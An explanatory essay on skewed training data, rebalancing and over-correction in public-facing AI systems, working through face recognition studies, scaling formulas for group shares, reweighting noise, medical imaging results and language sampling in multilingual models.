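# Fair representation and over-correction in AI systems that serve the public

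## Skewed data, rebalancing and what counts as over-correction

Governments and companies use AI systems to screen benefit claims, match faces, answer questions and generate images for large, diverse populations. Many of these systems learn from data that contains few examples of some groups, and they tend to serve those groups worse. They may make more mistakes about people in these groups, wrongly flag them as suspicious more often, or rarely show them in images. Developers usually respond by giving these groups more weight at some stage of building the system. A correction becomes an over-correction when it goes further than a stated standard allows. People who complain of over-correction often don't state their standard, and the same change can go too far by one standard and not far enough by another.

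### How a model learns, and what an average hides

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. To train one to tell men from women in photographs, for example, developers gather thousands of photographs labelled with the right answer. The model produces an answer for each photograph, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong that answer is. The training program then adjusts the numbers to reduce the average loss over all the examples, and repeats the process many times. Chatbots and image generators start in broadly the same way, on enormous collections of text and pictures. Developers then tune the model's behaviour in a stage called post-training, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

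The basic training procedure doesn't refer to groups. If a rule of thumb works for 98% of the examples and fails for the other 2%, the failures add little to the average loss, so training does little to correct the rule.

Some groups are scarce in the data because they are small, and others because of how the data was collected. As Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) point out in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, developers often reuse records collected for another purpose or scrape whatever is on the internet. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) give the example of a collection of celebrity faces, long the standard test for face recognition, that was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Dataset builders also tend to use face-detection software to pick out usable pictures, which excludes any face the software misses.

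Two quantities are easy to confuse at this point. The group share is the fraction of the training data that comes from a group. The population share is the fraction of the people a system serves who belong to that group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, who use "allocation" for the group share, write the loss over the whole public as a weighted average:

overall loss = sum over all groups of (population share × loss for that group)

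Suppose a group is 10% of the public, and a system makes errors on 30% of that group but only 2% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2%, or 4.8%, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

*Gender Shades* is the historical example of skewed data. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The programs' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

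"Gender Shades" found that Microsoft's gender classifier was wrong for 20.8% of darker-skinned women, 6.0% of darker-skinned men, 1.7% of lighter-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Its overall error rate was 6.3% on a fairly balanced test set. If the same four rates applied to the mix of people in IJB-A, a US government test set in which only 4.4% of subjects were darker-skinned women, the overall error rate would fall to about 2.2%, even though the rate for darker-skinned women would still be 20.8%.

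Skewed training data is the natural explanation for those gaps, but this is an inference, because none of the three companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru tested one rival explanation, picture quality, by looking only at the South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting and included both lighter and darker subjects. The pattern held. For the related task of face matching, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two kinds of error. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches, where a program takes two people for one, differ between groups even in good photographs, and under-representation in the training data is one possible cause. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph, for instance on whether the lighting leaves dark skin underexposed, which a fuller training set does not fix.

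Since 2018, all three companies have released versions with much smaller gaps. But Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that disparities between groups persist in face matching.

### Fair representation: of what, and in what proportion?

Rebalancing means changing the group shares in the training data. It requires a target, and "make the data representative" doesn't specify one. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word through more than a century of use and conclude that it usually needs further specification. In the 1890s the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer wanted a sample to be an approximate miniature of the population. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the idea to the sampling method instead of the sample itself. A survey can deliberately include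 too many people from a small group and still give correct results for the country, as long as the statistician knows each person's chance of selection and weights the answers accordingly.

In machine learning, the main split is between what Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call reflection, where the data mirror the population, and coverage, where the data include the population's full variety, whatever the proportions. They reviewed 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a leading 2021 conference. Coverage was used in 61% of the papers and the idea of a miniature of the population in 14% (a paper could use several notions), while ten papers only asserted that their data were representative. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) sets out one common version of coverage, which requires a minimum number of examples from each group, regardless of how many the others have.

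The targets can differ widely, as an invented case shows. An island minority makes up 10% of a country's population, 40% of its fishing crews, 3% of its airline pilots and 25% of the clients of its public employment service. The service wants 100,000 photographs of people at work to train a model that will both check clients' identities and illustrate job advertisements.

| Meaning of "fair representation" | Photographs of islanders, out of 100,000 |
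|---|---|
| Match the population | 10,000 |
| Match the users | 25,000 |
| Match the activity depicted | 40% of the fishing pictures, 3% of the pilot pictures |
| Equal shares for the two groups | 50,000 |
| Coverage, with a minimum of, say, 5,000 | 5,000 or more |
| Equal accuracy | Unknown until someone measures |

To work out the last row, suppose that error falls with the square root of the number of photographs, so that four times as many photographs halve a group's error, and that pictures of one group teach the model nothing about the other. (In practice they usually teach it something.) The split that gives equal accuracy then depends on how hard each group is to recognise, and not on the islanders' 10% share in the census. If the two groups are equally hard, it takes 50,000 photographs of each. If the model makes twice as many errors on islanders at any given number of photographs,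 perhaps because the light on the islands is poor, it takes 80,000 photographs of islanders and 20,000 of everybody else.

Matching the population is the most intuitive of these targets, but it is a rather weak one for a system meant to serve everyone, because a model doesn't need fewer examples to recognise islanders just because there are few of them. It may not even be the best target for average performance. Rolf and colleagues show, under a simple model of learning, that when groups benefit equally from data, the lowest average loss comes from a training set that over-represents the minority. In pictures, however, the proportions matter in themselves, since viewers of a set of illustrations of fishing crews get an impression of who fishes.

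Because groups overlap, photographs balanced by ethnicity may still include few women among the islanders. Anyone who tries to balance ethnicity, sex and age together will find almost no examples of some combinations. Someone has to choose which divisions count, and a choice that sounds neutral can still exclude people. Chasalow and Levy cite *Middletown*, a famous 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, whose researchers wanted a city as representative as possible of American life but left its Black residents out of the results.

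### Where a correction can enter

Developers can correct for a group at no fewer than seven points, which run roughly from the earliest to the latest:

1. Collecting data. After *Gender Shades*, Microsoft expanded its training data and began new collection with a focus on skin tone, gender and age. It also improved the classifier itself, according to the company statement that Gizmodo quoted, so the new data cannot take all the credit for the smaller gaps.
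2. Resampling: repeating examples from a scarce group, or dropping examples from a plentiful one. Repetition adds no new information, and dropping throws some away.
3. Reweighting: making some examples count for more in the average without adding any. The standard weight is population share divided by group share. A group that is 10% of the public and 2% of the data gets a weight of 5, and so does every mislabelled photograph in it, which is why large weights make results erratic.
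4. Changing the training objective. The program can minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, in place of the average over everyone.
5. Post-training. Raters or written guidelines can reward a chatbot or image generator for showing a range of people, or for avoiding certain remarks about them.
6. Rewriting the user's prompt. Software that sits between the user and an image generator can add words about ethnicity or sex to a request before passing it on. The model stays as it was.
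7. Moving a decision threshold. Many systems compute a score and act when it passes a cut-off, and raising or lowering the cut-off trades false alarms against misses.

Only collecting, resampling and reweighting data count as rebalancing. Rolf and colleagues found in their experiments that reweighting and worst-group objectives can help when a group is scarce, but less than starting with a well-composed dataset.

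Thresholds get less attention than data but can matter a great deal. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that a face-search system normally applies one fixed threshold because it usually cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the photograph. The same threshold can produce very different error rates for different groups. In one of NIST's examples, false alarms were about 200 times as frequent for East Asian women as for European women. The test database held over three times as many East Asian women, which raises the chance of a false match but accounts for only a small part of the gap. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of European women.

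British police had this problem in 2025 with the facial recognition algorithm they used to search the Police National Database. In tests, its false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, with Black women at 9.9% and Black men at 0.4%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The remedy was a different algorithm. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that it can run with high accuracy at settings that show no significant variation between groups. False matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

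Several of the best-known over-corrections did not come from rebalanced data, so it is important to establish where a correction entered before assigning blame. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically false pictures of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, admitted that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. An audit of group shares in the training data would have missed the problem. Likewise, when a chatbot favours one group over another, the cause may lie in post-training or the wording of the prompt as well as in the data. Amsterdam's experimental model for screening welfare applications is a well-known contrasting case, in which the city did reweight the data.

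### Four kinds of over-correction

The word covers at least four failures, and a system can have any one of them without the rest.

Lost accuracy for other groups is the one that engineers usually mean. Go back to the employment service, with its harder island photographs, and say that a dataset matching the population gives an error rate of 6% for islanders and 1% for everyone else. Moving to 80,000 island photographs brings both groups to about 2.1%. That is parity, meaning equality between groups on a chosen measure (here, the error rate). Whether it is also over-correction depends on the standard:

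- Under a no-harm rule, by which no group may end up worse served than at a stated baseline, it is, since the majority's error has doubled.
- By average error among the service's clients, a quarter of whom are islanders, it is too, though less obviously. The average starts at 2.25%, falls to about 1.7% at some 43,000 island photographs, and has climbed back to 2.1% by 80,000.
- Under the worst-off-group rule, which picks the option where the worst-served group does best, it is exactly right, and stopping any earlier would be under-correction.

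The islanders at least gained something. In levelling down, the better-served group loses and nobody gains.

A different complaint is that the bias has reversed direction, so that a system that used to treat one group worse now treats another group worse. Whether it has depends on which kind of parity is meant. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard define two common kinds. Demographic parity requires that the same fraction of each group receive a given decision. Equalised odds requires that the fractions be equal across groups both among people for whom the decision would be right and among those for whom it would be wrong.

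Suppose a welfare office has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 100 applications in group A and 200 in group B contain serious errors. A model flags 60% of the faulty applications and 10% of the sound ones in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds but flags 150 people in A and 200 in B. An official notices the difference and raises the threshold for group B until the model flags 150 people there too, 105 with faulty applications and 45 with sound ones. This removes the bias as measured by demographic parity but creates one as measured by the false positive rate, because the model now wrongly flags 10% of the sound applications in A and under 6% of those in B.

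More data cannot settle which description is true. Face recognition has the same problem: research described in *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) found that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias in that field.

Whether a depiction is false to its subject depends on what the image is supposed to represent, not on error rates. Historians can check a picture of a particular historical army against the record. A request for someone walking a dog doesn't refer to any particular person, so an image generator that varies the dog-walkers' ethnicity has falsified nothing. Raghavan makes roughly the same distinction between open requests and requests for a specific type of person or a specific cultural or historical setting. Requests that fall between these two kinds are harder to judge. In the invented country, "a fishing crew" could mean the crews as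 they are, with 40% islanders, or any crew that might exist. Until someone specifies which, a set of pictures in which half the crew are islanders is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

People accuse systems that rank or choose of favouring a group at equal merit, that is, of preferring one of two applicants because of their group when the two are alike in everything relevant. Researchers can test for this by changing only the name on a CV and checking whether the ranking changes. The test needs no outcome data, which makes it cheap and popular, but it depends on a judgement about what is relevant. If a qualification is harder for islanders to obtain, an islander who has it may be more able than another applicant with an identical CV, and someone could defend preferring the islander on the grounds that this better reflects ability. Someone else could reply that the employer advertised for the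 qualification and both applicants have it. Swapping names can't settle this disagreement about what merit is.

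## What more data for one group costs the others

The employment service in the invented country can raise the islanders' share of its 100,000 photographs in two ways. It can commission more photographs of islanders and keep all its existing ones, which costs money but usually doesn't reduce accuracy for anyone else. Or it can keep the total at 100,000 and replace some of its other photographs with ones of islanders, which makes the system somewhat less accurate for the majority.

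Adding data for one group often means having less for others. Budgets for collecting and labelling are limited, so money spent photographing one group can't be spent photographing another. Developers who even out the numbers by dropping examples change each group's share of the dataset, and reweighting changes the groups' effective shares.

### The scaling model

Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for how a group's loss depends on the data:

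loss for a group = σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

The first term shrinks as the number of examples from the group itself, n_g, grows. σ² is larger for groups that are harder to learn, and p sets how fast extra examples help. Halving this term takes twice as many examples at p = 1 and four times as many at p = 0.5. The second term shrinks as the total number of examples from all groups, n, grows, and τ² and q play the same roles in it. The last term, δ, is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, for instance because some photographs are too blurred to use. Groups can differ in σ, τ and δ, but p and q are the same for all groups in the basic version.

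In this model, adding examples from one group lowers that group's loss through both of the first two terms, and lowers everyone else's a little through the second. Shifting shares leaves n alone, so only the first term changes: it falls for the group that gains examples and rises for the group that loses them. The average loss over the whole public is lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to

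(γσ²)^(1/(p+1))

where γ is the group's population share. The size of the dataset doesn't come into it.

Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the public, p and σ are 1 for both groups, and the other terms are zero. In units where a group that supplied the whole dataset would have a loss of 1, each group's loss is 1 divided by its share of the data.

| Minority's share of the data | Minority loss | Majority loss | Average loss |
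|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 4 | 3.73 |

Raising the minority's share of the training data from 10% to 25% cuts its loss by 6 and adds only 0.22 to the majority's. Even with the majority nine times as large, the minority's improvement lowers the average loss by 0.6, while the majority's increase raises it by only 0.2. Some over-representation lowers the average because of diminishing returns: the minority has so few examples that each new one helps a lot, while the majority has so many that removing some has little effect. By 25% the two effects balance, and beyond that the average loss rises.

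How far to raise the group's share of the data depends on the standard. A rule against making any group worse off than it was at 10% rules out even an increase to 25%. Minimising average loss favours 25%, and minimising the worst-off group's loss favours 50%. At 50%, average loss is no higher than it was at 10%, but the majority's loss is 80% higher. None of the three standards supports 75%.

Adding data is better on every count, if the developer can afford it. The dataset has to grow by 15% to bring the minority's loss down to 4 without changing the majority's examples, and the average loss falls to 1.4. It has to grow by 80% to make the two losses equal at 1.11.

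The result is sensitive to p. When p falls from 1 to 0.5, the best share for the 10% minority drops from 25% to about 19%, and the improvement in average loss over the 10% mix shrinks from 20% to about 3%. When the data matches the population and p = 1, one more minority example lowers the minority's loss 81 times as much as one more majority example lowers the majority's, which easily outweighs the majority being nine times larger. At p = 0.5 the ratio is 27, which is much closer to nine. As p approaches zero, the ratio approaches 9 and the best share approaches the population share.

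The best split also depends on how hard each group is to learn. The turning point of about 43,000 island photographs in the employment service's case comes from this formula, with a population share of 25%, p = 0.5 and σ² twice as large for islanders. If a minority is no harder to learn than the majority, average loss is always lowest when the minority has less than half the data, so average accuracy alone can't justify giving it most of the data.

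Equal loss is a different target and can require giving one group a far larger share of the data. Ignoring the second and third terms, a group that is twice as hard needs two-thirds of the data to reach equal loss at p = 1, 80% at p = 0.5 and 97% at p = 0.2.

### Five datasets

Rolf and colleagues then varied each group's share of five real datasets while keeping the total size fixed. The datasets held pictures of animals and vehicles, skin lesions of older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, records of online students with more and less education, and US census records of women and men.

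Average loss changed little across the middle range of shares and rose steeply at the extremes. The rise began once animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set of animal and vehicle pictures, and once patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20% of the skin lesion set. Within the middle range, the losses of individual groups changed considerably more than the average did. A developer can therefore often improve results for one group a lot without raising average loss much, though the average again does not show how much worse the results became for the other group.

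The fitted values of p were about 0.5 for animals and vehicles, and 0.21 or lower for the other eight groups. At p = 0.2, doubling a group's data lowers the first term of its loss by only 13%, and the best share for a 10% minority is about 14%. In the three datasets without images, the total amount of data also mattered more than the amount from the group itself. Both findings weaken the case for using heavy over-representation to improve average accuracy, although the individual estimates are uncertain and many combinations of values fit the same data.

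Reweighting the existing examples helped less than one might expect from the formula. It made little difference on the student and census data, and it raised the loss on the book reviews.

Rolf and colleagues tested whether a small pilot could find the best mix of book reviews in advance. They drew 2,500 reviews of each genre, fitted the formula, and chose the mix that the formula predicted would give the lowest loss for the worse-off genre in a larger dataset. Averaged over ten attempts, this beat both equal shares and population shares. But for a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot. A developer who can run only one pilot therefore can't count on getting the average result.

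### Why large weights make results noisy

Reweighting seems to improve the mix without a tradeoff, since nobody has to take new photographs or discard existing ones. A group that supplies 10% of the examples can count for half of the average if each of its examples gets a weight of 5 and each of the others gets a weight of 0.56.

Large weights add noise because they magnify whatever is odd or wrong about an example. Variance, the usual measure of noise, grows with the square of the weight, so an example with a weight of 5 contributes 25 times as much variance as one with a weight of 1.

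Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, worked this out for a simple statistical model with two groups that follow the same pattern but have different baselines. If a group supplies a share s of the examples and the weights make it count for a share w, the variance is multiplied by

w²/s + (1−w)²/(1−s)

With s at 10% and w at 50%, this comes to 2.5 + 0.28, or about 2.8. The result is about as noisy as if the developer had trained without weights on just over a third of the dataset.

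The standard weights, which make the data match the target population exactly, are best only when data is unlimited. With less data, the best effective share lies between the group's actual share and the target. Suppose that one group makes up 10% of a dataset of 1,000 examples with 50 measurements each, that the two groups' baselines are one unit apart, and that the random variation in outcomes has a variance of 1. If the target is a public split evenly between the groups, the best effective share for the smaller group is about 36%, according to the formula of Holstege and colleagues. With 10,000 examples it is about 48%. A developer with the smaller dataset who raises the share to 50% has over-corrected, because the expected loss on that evenly split public is higher than it would be at 36%.

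Holstege and colleagues also tested five reweighting methods on three standard datasets, and compared each method's usual weights with weights tuned on held-out data. The tuned weights did better in 12 of the 15 cases, by a fairly lenient statistical test. Most of the gains were below one percentage point, though the largest was 5.6 points. Gains were larger on the smallest dataset, where the noise is worst.

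Collecting more examples from a group and giving each one a smaller weight avoids much of the problem. Rolf and colleagues prove that if a group's weight is too large for the variability of its losses, another combination of shares and weights estimates the same average with less noise, and that this combination always includes more examples from the group.

### Extra data can do harm

Rolf and colleagues found an exception to the scaling model, under which more data from anyone can only help. Their skin-lesion images came from several studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. When they left that study out, the model's AUROC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one. The improvement may be partly because the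 excluded study had such a different proportion of cancers from the others.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, looked for the same effect in intensive care. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one of 12 US hospitals, added 1,000 more from the same hospital or another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group. For Black patients, the best addition raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average, the median by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. For white patients, the changes were +2.3, +0.7 and −3.4. Additions that raised a group's share of the training data did not reliably help that group.

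At one hospital, adding data improved accuracy for white and Black patients but lowered it almost every time for patients in the category "other". That category made up about 5% of the hospital's patients, or about 20 people in a test set of 400, so a few patients could account for the drop. I would not rely much on any single result, but the general lack of a relationship between patient counts and accuracy held across the hospitals and in a second dataset.

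Tan and colleagues suggest checking whether new data moves the model's predicted rate of an outcome away from the group's true rate, rather than counting how many people from the group it includes. If a model predicts death for 15% of a group and 10% die, it must be wrong about at least 5% of the group. Adding data that widened this gap tended to lower accuracy. This is partly arithmetic, because the gap is part of the error, but it explains how a hospital with many patients from a group can still be a bad source of data about that group elsewhere.

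### When the mix makes little difference

In the scaling model, if σ is zero for every group, a group's own examples help it no more than other groups' examples do, so rebalancing the mix neither harms the majority nor helps the minority.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, measured how close real systems come to this. They used datasets of chest X-rays, skin images, online comments and handwritten digits. For each dataset, they tuned the last layer of an already trained model on eleven mixes of examples, raising a given group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points while keeping the total fixed. They then fitted a straight line to the group's accuracy as its share rose. On the three real-world datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that the group's accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points when its share goes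 from 0% to 100%.

In the chest X-rays, the slope for age was about zero, meaning the model did about as well on older patients whether or not the tuning data included any. But its earlier training had already included a random sample of patients, so this doesn't show that a developer could leave older people out altogether. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects on loss were up to ten times as strong.

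They first checked three common explanations for these differences, and none consistently predicted which groups would benefit from more data. The explanations were that a group benefits if it was scarce in the earlier training data, if the model initially did badly on it, or if its correct answers were unevenly distributed. Patients with support devices such as tubes, for example, made up less than 20% of the earlier training data but gained nothing from a larger share.

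How separately the model represents the groups did predict it. Before an image model gives an answer, it turns the picture into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. If men's healthy lungs produce much the same numbers as women's healthy lungs, and the same is true of diseased lungs, then a picture of a man's lungs trains the last layer in the same way as a picture of a woman's. If the numbers differ between men and women, the model needs examples of both.

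Alloula and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a model to tell odd from even. The model represented red and green digits similarly, and changing the share of each colour had almost no effect. The difference between its representations of low and high digits was about twice as large, and its accuracy on each of these groups dropped sharply as that group's share fell.

Alloula and colleagues also prove that when only the last layer changes, the difference in a group's accuracy between two mixes can't exceed twice the distance between the groups' representations plus the change in overall accuracy. This limit is loose. For low and high digits, the distance was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would allow a difference of 34 percentage points before counting any change in overall accuracy. The correlation between distance and slope is stronger evidence, and it appeared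 in all three real-world datasets and in the models trained from scratch. When they trained a model to keep the groups' representations closer together, the slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00. That fits the explanation, but the slope was already very small.

Measuring the distance is useful to developers because it takes much less computation than training a model on every possible mix. Alloula and colleagues tried this on two large radiology models. The models' representations differed more by the angle of the X-ray than by sex or ethnicity, so the researchers predicted that balancing the data by angle would matter more. Doing so raised the average accuracy of the groups by two or three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race did little.

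In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the balanced mix is the only good one. They defined each group by the right answer and some other attribute, for example water birds photographed over land. In a mathematical model with four such groups, the balanced mix had an accuracy of 0.921 averaged over the groups, and a tenth of all mixes reached at least 0.918. They then trained models on 343 mixes of each of four datasets, three of images and one of text. Many unbalanced mixes did about as well as the balanced one, and some did better.

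"Many" here means roughly one mix in ten, so a mix picked at random would probably be worse than a balanced one. But the finding matters when examples of one group are scarce or expensive. Pan and colleagues calculate which change in the shares would raise accuracy fastest, and from some starting mixes that change does not lead towards balance. In three such cases that they tested on each dataset, making the calculated change improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards equal shares.

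### Equal numbers can leave a misleading clue in place

Balancing a dataset can also fail if the developer balances the wrong thing. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, about half of the women have blond hair but only about 7% of the men. A model trained to detect blond hair can use a person's sex as a clue, and will then tend to miss blond men. To prevent this, the developer needs a dataset in which the same fraction of each sex is blond, because including equal numbers of men and women would still leave blond hair much more common among the women.

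Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) tested data balancing on CelebA in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. On a balanced test set, accuracy for the worst-served combination of sex and hair colour rose from 31% to 67%, and overall accuracy rose from 79% to 84%. Accuracy for the worst-served combination was still 17 points below the overall figure.

They also worked out two conditions that together guarantee joint balancing will succeed. First, for any given answer, the features that really show it must look the same in both groups, so blond hair on a man must look like blond hair on a woman. Second, everything else in the picture must depend only on the group, with no separate link to the answer.

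To see what happens when these conditions fail, Schrouff and colleagues added artificial clues to handwritten digits and asked models whether each digit was low or high:

- With a band of coloured noise as the only false clue, balancing raised accuracy for the worst-served combination from 38% to 84%.
- With a second false clue that nobody had balanced, accuracy for the worst-served combination was 56%, against 65% overall.
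- With a colour that depended on both the group and the answer, accuracy for the worst-served combination was zero, even after balancing.

The direction of cause and effect also matters. Hair colour affects how a photograph looks, whereas the text of a product review determines whether readers find it helpful. When a model predicts helpfulness, selecting examples by their answers therefore creates new links between the text and the group. Joint balancing made the model more even in that task, but its accuracy on data like its own training data was only 57%, compared with 66% for a model trained on equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful reviews without joint balancing. For CelebA, Schrouff and colleagues suspect that there is another clue linked to hair colour. If so, collecting more photographs of blond men would not be enough to close the gap.

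### Balanced faces

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes a common assumption that balancing the usual training sets, which contain more men and more white people, should remove most or all of the gaps in accuracy. Researchers have tested this assumption directly and found little support for it.

In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained 42 networks to match faces, using two training sets, three training methods and seven mixes of men and women. With equal numbers of each sex, the networks were still more accurate for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. Accuracy for men was highest with all-male training data in 20 of 24 cases, but accuracy for women was highest with all-female data in only 6 of 24. Training on photographs of men evidently helped the networks match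 women.

For the most accurate combination of training set and method, the gap between men's and women's accuracy was smallest on all four test sets when the training data was 75% women. (The paper's abstract reports that the gap was smallest with more men, but its tables and conclusions both give 75% women.) On one set of portraits of white people, going from 50% to 75% women raised women's accuracy from 97.45% to 97.57% and lowered men's from 99.24% to 98.59%. On a much harder set of celebrity images from the web, the same change narrowed the gap only because men's accuracy fell more (from 52% to 38%) than women's (from 27% to 24%).

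The results for race are similar. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) varied the mix of four racial categories and found that equal shares gave neither the highest average accuracy nor the smallest differences between groups. Mixes of African and Caucasian faces tended to give the highest accuracy, and various mixes that included African faces gave the smallest differences.

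One possible reason is that equal counts are a crude measure of balance. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that the training images within one ethnic category do not all contribute equally to a model's ability to tell people in that category apart. A table of group shares does not show whether the faces in each group are similar or varied.

Balancing the data does sometimes work. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) introduced BalancedFace, a set of real photographs designed to have equal shares for 189 combinations of age, race and sex. When a standard model was trained on it to tell men from women, the largest performance gap between racial groups was less than half that of the same kind of model trained on the next-best dataset, with a minimal loss of overall accuracy. This doesn't contradict Albiero's result, because telling men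 from women is a different task from matching faces.

In October 2026, *SynthFaces* reported a more visible tradeoff in face matching. The model trained on its balanced dataset was the most even across racial groups on four of five standard tests. At a strict setting, the model's ratio of missed matches between racial groups averaged 1.10 (1 is parity), compared with 1.53 for a model trained on a rival dataset. However, its overall accuracy was lower. The datasets differ in more than their group shares, so balance may not fully explain either the evenness or the lost accuracy.

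### Balanced patients

In medical imaging, moving the training data closer to balance often stops helping early. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) varied the proportion of male and female patients in the training data. The standard model did substantially worse on women when the data was all or almost all male. It did about equally well on both sexes when the data was balanced or mostly female, and did worse on men only when the data was all female. Performance on men fell little as their share shrank, which suggests that in this task a correction in women's favour could go well past balance before it made results worse for anyone.

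In other medical tests that Alloula and colleagues cite, accuracy on images of women stayed the same, or sometimes fell, as the share of female images grew.

Some gaps in medical imaging have little to do with how much the model has learned about each group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 models that detect conditions in chest X-rays. Within similar sets of patients, none of the models showed a significant average difference by race or sex in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. But 101 to 107 of them, depending on how the patients were grouped, had significantly different false alarm rates for men and women. The test could have missed modest differences in AUROC, because in one version a typical model needed a gap of about 0.035 between the sexes to count as significant.

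The likely cause is the use of a single threshold for everyone, which NIST also describes in face search. A hospital could spend its whole data budget on more X-rays of the sex with more false alarms and still not remove the difference.

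## Dividing one model among many languages

A chatbot's users also fall into groups by language, and developers openly rebalance training data among languages. Most languages have far less text on the web than English. mC4, a collection of web pages in about 100 languages, contains 92,000 times as much English as Yoruba, a West African language, according to *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023). A model trained on web text in its original proportions would learn very little Yoruba.

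Some developers present the correction as a matter of fairness. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) aim to promote "linguistic equity" among 34 European languages. They criticise an earlier European model, EuroLLM, because English makes up about half of its training data and the smaller European languages together make up only 9%.

### The sampling rule

During training, a program keeps picking a language at random and then takes some text in that language. Under the most common rule, the chance of picking a language with n examples is proportional to

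n^α

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that the developer chooses. At α = 1, each language's share of the training matches its share of the available text. At α = 0, all languages get equal shares.

Suppose one language has 99 million sentences and another has 1 million, and the training run is 100 million sentences long. At α = 0.3, 99^0.3 is about 3.97 and 1^0.3 is 1, so the smaller language gets 1/4.97 of the training run, or about 20%. That is about 20 million sentences, so the program goes through the language's 1 million sentences about 20 times.

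| α | Smaller language's share | Passes over its text | Passes over the larger language's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 4 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 0.51 |

Google's early multilingual model mBERT used α = 0.7, and the later XLM-R and mT5 used 0.3.

With only two languages, α = 0.3 reduces the larger one's share of the training by a fifth. The reduction can be far greater when there are many small languages. If English supplies half of the text and 100 other languages supply 0.5% each, English drops to under 4% of the training, while each of the others rises only to about 1%.

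A more targeted boost can help scarce languages with little loss to the others. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) raised seven scarce languages from a combined 0.8% of the data to 1% each, a thousandfold increase for Maori. Results improved for those languages and fell slightly for the plentiful ones.

### What repeated text is worth

The first time a model trains on a sentence, it can learn things that help with other sentences. After many passes, it predicts that sentence well, and further training mostly teaches it details that occur nowhere else. Engineers call this overfitting. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repeating data helps, but with diminishing returns.

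In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how the value of text declines as a model trains on it repeatedly. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) A second pass over the same text was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated text fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes in shorter training runs, and after about ten in the longest. With the amount of text fixed, more passes began to make the model worse after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), but after only about four for one with 2 billion.

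The limit also depends on the text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that carefully selected German text kept helping well beyond four passes, whereas *EstLLM* (2026), which gave an existing model further training in Estonian, found no substantial benefit beyond the first.

At α = 0.3, a training run as long as mT5's goes through the data for the scarcest languages more than 100 times. Chung and colleagues found clear overfitting on Yoruba in their largest model and none in a smaller one. The damage may also extend to other languages. They cite an earlier finding that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times can be as harmful as halving the model's size.

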